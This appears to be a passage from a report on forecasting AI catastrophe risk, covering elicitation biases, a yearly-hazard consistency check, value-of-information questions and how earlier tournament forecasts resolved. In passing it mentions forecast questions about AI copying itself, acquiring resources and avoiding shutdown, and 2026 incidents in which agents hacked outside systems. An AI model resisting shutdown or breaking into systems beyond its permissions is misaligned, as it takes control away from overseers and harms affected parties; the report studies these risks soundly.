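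The assumption about safeguards matters less. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, an unconditional forecast for dangerous capabilities would lie between 12% and 21.5%. The study deliberately described the safeguards briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Combining the 18 areas into one forecast would be a mistake. If each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the areas overlap (an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong to two of them), and according to the study, its experts never estimated the combined risk.

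### Words, percentages and odds

Some of the best-known warnings about AI, such as Christiano's "meaningful risk", contain no number. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how readers can misunderstand such phrases. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Their report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly took the phrase to mean something better.

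People can also take the same phrase to mean different probabilities for different events. Most people take "a good chance" to mean a higher probability when it describes being assaulted than when it describes rain. If extinction has a similar effect, readers of a vague warning may infer a higher probability than its author meant.

Asking for a number doesn't remove the problem. In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. A follow-up survey of the same sample gave examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median fell to about 1 in 30 million, or roughly a millionth of the first answer. (Another account of the survey gives 1 in 15 million.)

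The follow-up changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples made the difference. Both could matter, because 5% feels low on a scale from 0 to 100, and someone who has just read about one-in-a-million accidents may start from that number and adjust. Neither median is good evidence of what the public believes.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee discussed this result in a personal capacity under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The employee thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but the employee also noted that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied". The participants had seen earlier expert estimates, where available, in their background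 material, and these could have influenced them much as the examples influenced the public.

The way a probability is written can also mislead readers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies for risks below 1%, but warns against comparing odds with different denominators, because people may think a bigger denominator means a bigger risk. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction by 2030 were 1 in 1,000,000 among superforecasters and 1 in 5,000 among AI experts, which are easier to compare as 1 in a million and 200 in a million.

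### Why answers about 2030 are more fragile

Most forecasters answer in round numbers. Mellers and colleagues studied geopolitical forecasting tournaments held between 2011 and 2015, and found that the average forecaster used between 22 and 30 different probabilities a year, compared with the 21 available to someone who answers only in multiples of 5%. Rounding this way has little effect on a forecast of about 40%, but a forecaster who does it can't express a probability of 0.3%.

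Even whole percentages are too coarse for most forecasts of catastrophe by 2030. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.4% by 2030 and 8.4% by 2100, and another puts it at 0.6% and 8.6%. Rounded to whole percentages, their answers for 2100 are 8% and 9%, which are still close. Their answers for 2030 are 0% and 1%, so the first person seems to rule out a catastrophe that the second takes seriously.

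The extra detail in a more precise forecast can contain real information. When researchers rounded superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10%, the predictions became less accurate. But it would take many thousands of resolved questions to find out whether anyone can tell a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.001%.

An answer of exactly zero is even harder to interpret. The forecaster may think the event is impossible, or only too unlikely to bother with. The reanalysis of the tournament plotted zeros as one in a quadrillion. Using one in a million instead would have moved them by nine orders of magnitude. The replacement value doesn't affect a group's median as long as it is below the median and fewer than half of the group answered zero.

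Logarithmic scales also magnify small differences. One in a billion is as far from one in a hundred million as 1% is from 10%, although the first gap is only nine chances in a billion. If people's answers vary by a tenth of a percentage point from day to day, an answer of 0.2% could fall anywhere between 0.1% and 0.3%, a threefold range, while an answer of 10% would hardly change.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give another reason to distrust tiny probabilities. They point out that an expert's calculated risk assumes the argument behind it is sound. If the argument is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen, the estimate is suspect. Suppose a forecaster's reasoning gives a one in a million chance of extinction by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, the same as the superforecasters' medians. Suppose also a 1% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, in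 which case the risk is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. Allowing for this raises the 2100 forecast only to 0.48%, but it multiplies the 2030 forecast by about a hundred, to 0.01%.

The superforecasters may have already allowed for such mistakes. If so, a median of one in a million implies great confidence, since even a 1% chance of being wrong would push the estimate above that unless the risk in that case were below one in 10,000.

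These problems can also affect answers about 2100. The millionfold drop in the public survey was in answers about that year, and the public's answers about AI extinction were spread about equally widely at all three dates. If difficulty with tiny numbers were the only reason experts' answers spread out more for 2030, the public's answers should have done so too. But the public's answers varied so much at every date that any extra spread for 2030 might not be visible.

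### Three months or six

People can also pay too little attention to how long a period a question covers. During the Syrian civil war, Mellers and Tetlock's research team asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and others how likely it was to fall within six. The last column shows the risk that their answers imply for months four to six, if the regime survived the first three.

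| Forecasters | Within three months | Within six months | Implied risk in months four to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 10.6% |

If the hazard is constant, a 40% chance over three months becomes 64% over six, and 15% becomes 28%. The superforecasters' answers were close to this pattern, while the regular forecasters gave nearly the same probability for both periods. This example is unusually extreme. On other questions in these experiments, the regular forecasters adjusted for the time span, but too little.

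In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) links this mistake to attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. Here the easier question might be whether the regime seems shaky, and the answer to that doesn't depend on the deadline. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes sensitivity to time, place and quantity as a skill that superforecasters acquired through forecasting. In the same paper, superforecasters did at least as well as regular forecasters and undergraduates on several laboratory tests of judgment, but none of those tests varied the time span.

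Some people give probabilities for different time periods that contradict each other. In a survey of older people in India, *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* found that about a quarter of respondents did this when asked about their chances of living another one, five and ten years. For example, 27% gave themselves a better chance of living ten more years than of living one more year.

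A standard psychological test detects only one kind of contradiction, which is rating the same event as more likely over one year than over five. As *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics* describes it, people score a point if their one-year figure is no higher than their five-year figure, so someone who answered 40% to both would pass.

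Insensitivity to time would make a forecaster's answer for 2030 too close to their answer for 2100, so it can't explain why the tournament's forecasters placed so little of the century's risk before 2030. The tournament also asked about several dates, which makes the time span harder to overlook. Even so, the public's median probability of extinction through nuclear war was 1% by both 2030 and 2050, which taken literally means no risk between those dates.

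The problem is worse when people give a figure for only one period. The Delphi experts considered only the next five years, so we can't know whether they would have given similar answers for two years or ten. The same is true of anyone who gives a figure only for "the next decade".

### A consistency check for dated forecasts

Forecasters can test their own answers by converting them into yearly hazards. This needs only the cumulative risk at two dates:

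Yearly hazard between the dates = ln[(1 − earlier risk) ÷ (1 − later risk)] ÷ years between them

For the first period, the earlier risk is zero. Consider someone who, at the start of 2027, gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance by the end of 2030, 3% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Those answers look reasonable, but they imply these hazards:

| Period | Risk by the end | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 2% | 0.51% |
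| 2031–2050 | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2051–2100 | 10% | 0.15% |

These answers don't contradict each other, since none of them implies a negative hazard. But the yearly risk falls by nine-tenths in 2031 and then triples in 2051. That could happen if, for example, a dangerous few years end with strong controls that later weaken. A forecaster who doesn't have a reason like this in mind should change something. If they think the hazard won't fall after 2030, for instance, then 2% by 2030 implies at least 11.4% by 2050, which is already more than they gave for the whole century. They would have to lower the first answer, raise the later ones, or decide that they do expect the hazard to fall.

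The check also helps with a forecast for a single date, because it shows what that forecast implies about other dates. A 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 is an average hazard of 1.05% a year. If that rate continued, the risk by the end of 2100 would be about 54%. Someone who accepts the 10% but gives only 20% by the end of 2100 must think the yearly risk after 2036 will average about a sixth of what it was before.

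Forecasters should then work out what their answers imply for a period nobody asked about, such as the next twelve months, and see whether they believe the result. Someone can pass these tests by being consistent and still be badly wrong. Like the early shares, the check works properly only on one person's answers, not on a group's medians.

### Which findings are safe

The problems with tiny numbers have little effect on disagreements between answers of several per cent. If one person gives catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and another gives 10%, neither rounding nor the treatment of zeros can explain the difference, though the two might still have different outcomes in mind.

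The 2022 gap between AI experts and superforecasters is also hard to dismiss, because both groups answered the same questions in the same tournament. It is less certain that the gap was wider for 2030 than for 2100. For extinction, the ratio between the groups' medians was 200 for 2030 and 8 for 2100. The two ratios would be equal if the experts' 2030 median were five times too high and the superforecasters' five times too low. For catastrophe, the ratios were 35 and about 6, so an error in each 2030 median by a factor of two and a half would be enough. Errors of that size are possible, given how much the format changed the public's answers, although the experts and superforecasters had much more practice and time to think.

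The evidence that forecasters expected AI risk to come late looks stronger for the superforecasters than for the AI experts. The superforecasters' early share for catastrophe was about a twentieth of what a constant hazard would give, and their answers about natural disasters suggest that they could estimate small near-term risks. The AI experts' early share was about a quarter of the constant-hazard level, so the pattern would disappear if their 2030 median were four times too low.

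Among the 2026 forecasts, the difference between the LEAP experts' 0.3% and the AI models' 0.47% is too small to mean much. The LEAP experts' answers about slow and rapid progress are better evidence, because the same people answered both questions. Their median risk was higher under rapid progress at every date, as nearly everyone would expect. But the finding that rapid progress raises the risk more for 2030 than for 2100 depends on one very small number, the 0.08% for 2030 under slow progress. If that figure were 0.2%, rapid progress would multiply the risk by five at all three dates.

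The AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2030 span ten orders of magnitude. This range is the least reliable figure, and much of it may be noise. Counting how many experts put the risk above 0.1%, and how many above 1%, would measure their disagreement better, because the counts are the same whether a very low answer is one in a billion or zero.

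## What forecasts that have come due can settle

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts about AI have come due, and others will by the end of 2030. The results so far show that forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. These results have done little to change how dangerous people think AI is or to show whose judgment to trust.

### What an answer is worth

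Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer to a question. It depends on how likely they think each answer is and how much that answer would change their view, so an answer adds little if either is close to zero.

The sceptics and concerned participants who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 spent much of that time looking for valuable questions. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The researchers used those two figures and the participant's original forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

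If U is a catastrophe by 2100 and C is a yes, the value of information is:

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

To make the result easier to read, the researchers divided it by the value of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

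One question asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Yael, from the concerned group, gave this a 31.5% chance and existential catastrophe a 22.9% chance. A yes would raise Yael's forecast of catastrophe to 30.5%, and a no would lower it to 19.4%. For Yael, the formula gives the question 1.35% of the value of a perfect question. Blake, a sceptic, would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.20% to 0.22% after a yes and lower it to 0.196% after a no, so for Blake the question has about 0.01% of the value of a perfect one.

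On average, the answer would bring the two slightly closer together. They start 22.7 percentage points apart, and would be about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%, or an expected gap of 21.48 points. Blake and Yael were the median pair for one of the study's best questions, yet even they would move closer only if the evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried.

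### Where the two groups disagreed about 2030

The groups' near-term forecasts often differed widely. The last two columns show the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the question resolves yes and if it resolves no.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if yes / no, concerned | Risk if yes / no, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
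| US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
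| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question about mandatory testing produced one of the widest gaps, 80% against 10%, but the answer wouldn't change either group's median risk estimate. Sharp disagreements about the next few years can have little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

The evaluators' finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance. Some in the concerned group thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

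For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If prominent alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change.

A sceptic's low starting point also limits how much they can expect the answer to any question to change their estimate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that to 1% later, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. The failure to find a question that closes the gap therefore partly reflects how confident the sceptics already were, and doesn't show that events before 2030 are irrelevant.

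Some of these forecasts were also hasty. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on most questions, and their answers could change a lot when they had longer. In ten minutes, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that at least four of 12 proposed US policies on AI would be in place by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 15%. Participants later had about an hour to answer a version that required five of the 12. The concerned group's median fell to 36%, but the sceptics' rose to 50% even though the target was harder to reach.

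### Looking for better questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. Interviewees could also name a second event that would matter if the first had happened, so each person's answers formed a branching tree of possible futures.

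The researchers turned the trees into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their views. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

A score nine times as large as a very small one can still be small. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28% of what a perfect question would. The best interview question for 2030 scored 3.55%. It asked whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Another interview question, about whether AI would cause many deaths and people would fail to respond effectively, scored 6.34%, but it doesn't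 resolve until 2050.

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had aligned AI. McCaslin and colleagues treat this difference as weak evidence because each group was so small. But it matches the 2023 study, in which the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour before becoming much more worried.

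### What has happened since 2023

Of the questions from 2023 in the table, the one about mathematics has the clearest answer by December 2026. It covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, and the unsolved $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. For the question to formally resolve as yes, researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to agree that the key pieces of the solution were identified by prompting an AI system.

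The sceptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group had. If the participants reacted as they said they would, the median sceptic would now put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.1%, and the median concerned participant at 20% instead of 23.8%. The concerned group would therefore be slightly less worried after one of AI's greatest achievements. Perhaps they imagined a system that answered hard questions when prompted and otherwise did what people wanted, but they gave few reasons for their ten-minute forecasts.

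The other questions are harder to judge, because events have met part of their wording:

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US requires testing before deployment | Still open. The June 2026 executive order asks for testing, but the question needs a regulation that requires it. |
| Evaluators' finding | The 2026 incidents don't settle it. Agents broke into outside systems, but an evaluator must conclude that models have all three abilities. |
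| Developers disable a power-seeking AI | Partly met. The listed behaviours include autonomous hacking, which OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. It is debatable whether ending a test run counts as trying to disable the system. |

Another question was about escalating disasters, in which an AI kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, and then causes a disaster about ten times as large within three years. Such an escalation was one of the few events that would have alarmed the sceptics, raising their median to 1.3%. None of the incidents described earlier came close to the first threshold.

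Participants may not update as they predicted. The concerned group often said that particular policies would barely change their estimates, but three of its members lowered theirs during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. People may be poor at predicting how news will change their estimates, especially when they are asked about one event apart from everything that would come with it.

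### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

A better test of judgment comes from the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 that had resolved by the middle of 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

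| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the superforecasters were further off each time. Their median date for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, compared with 2030 for the experts.

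The four results are evidence for trusting the experts about AI, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because all of them reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Each result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four, which is the ratio between the groups' probabilities. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but this is valid only if the results are independent.

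Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their error on AI, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate.

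Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the method that extended the trend.

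### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have continued to expect slower progress than has occurred. The LEAP panel forecast METR's measure of how long a software task AI can handle. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The highest result for any AI was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. For the end of that year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

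On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reported. That result alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the rise the experts had expected by December. Companies have released several stronger models since then, so the final figure for 2026 will probably be well above all three medians.

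The experts' longer forecast assumed a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, which would bring the figure to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. After 2026, then, each doubling would have to take roughly two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date was 2028, much closer to what a steady trend would give. (These are medians again, so no single expert need have held both views.)

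The mathematics forecast was a clearer miss. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But the forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad were also too low, and Todd found the same pattern when comparing forecasts with the past 18 months of progress.

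Some of the record is good. An older Metaculus analysis of all the AI forecasts on its platform found that they clearly beat naive baselines. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think AI is unusually hard to forecast. A list of famous misses can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out the questions they did well on.

### Does faster progress mean earlier catastrophe?

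On one reading, these misses mean that near-term risk forecasts are too low. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress probably also predicted too late a date for the arrival of dangerous AI, and the risk by 2030 depends heavily on that date.

The LEAP experts' conditional forecasts suggest how large the correction might be. If a forecaster accepts their medians for slow and rapid progress, raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50% would increase the estimated risk of catastrophe from 0.31% to 0.54% by 2030, and from 4% to 6% by 2100. That is a substantial change, but far too small to raise a typical LEAP forecast to several per cent by 2030. For that, a forecaster would need to change their mind about how quickly dangerous AI causes harm, or how likely it is to do so, and a benchmark score is weak evidence about either. Someone who already expected rapid progress has no reason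 to raise their forecast.

The other reading is that forecasts of harm matter more than forecasts of capability, and very few forecasts of harm have come due. The distinction matters because, in the biological studies described earlier, experts expected AI to match top virologists on a test later than it did, but forecasters then overestimated how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory, at least with the models of mid-2025.

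The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence in favour of forecasters who have always given it a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, another gives 10%, and a reader trusts them equally. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe, the reader should favour the first forecaster by only 53% to 47%, because both thought that no catastrophe was by far the most likely outcome.

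Smaller harms would provide a better test. The LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 16% that AI will cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031. If another forecaster gave this 60% and it didn't happen, the result would favour the experts by a factor of about two. If it did happen, the result would favour the other forecaster by a factor of nearly four. Either result would be evidence about accidents and attacks, but only indirect evidence about the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

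### Whether short-range skill carries over

Participants in the 2022 tournament who were right about the last few years disagreed about the rest of the century. If they had agreed, that would have been useful evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate quarter was neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the rest.

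This result shows that skill on these 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI, doesn't favor either side. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions, but if both the concerned and the unconcerned include good forecasters, a reader can't settle the disagreement by comparing their records.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, treats the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters as the best available and puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects them. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, whose implied yearly risk of extinction was about 140 times lower than the experts'. The two groups later tied on accuracy, so their scores give no reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

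There is a little evidence on longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts forecasting slow-changing political matters over 25 years did better than simple base rates on at least some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. This is weaker evidence about AI forecasts for 2100, which cover about three times as many years and concern a technology that may change how everything else works.

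The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. Once these questions resolve, researchers can test forecasts made about eight years ahead and see whether the most accurate forecasters hold different views about catastrophe from the rest.

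AI systems that make forecasts now raise the same problem. Models from 2023 often did little better than chance on forecasting questions. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, although one of the differences was not statistically significant. In November 2026, Alexander reported that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind.

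The median concerned participant in 2023 gave a 33% chance, and the median sceptic 19%, that an AI in 2030 would be more accurate than the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. This is harder than matching one person, because a median cancels out many individual errors, but AI has already come close, several years before 2030.

The AI models' skill at ordinary questions is some reason to take their catastrophe forecasts seriously, but those forecasts depend on the abilities that researchers have tested least. They require estimating how fast AI will improve, which both AI models and human forecasters underestimated in 2026. They also require predicting what would follow if AI did improve quickly. That is a conditional question, and AI models did markedly worse on such questions about a year ago.

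A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas an AI can answer hundreds of questions about the next six months of AI progress and repeat the exercise the following week. Researchers could therefore find out fairly soon whether AI forecasters are still underestimating AI progress, and by how much.
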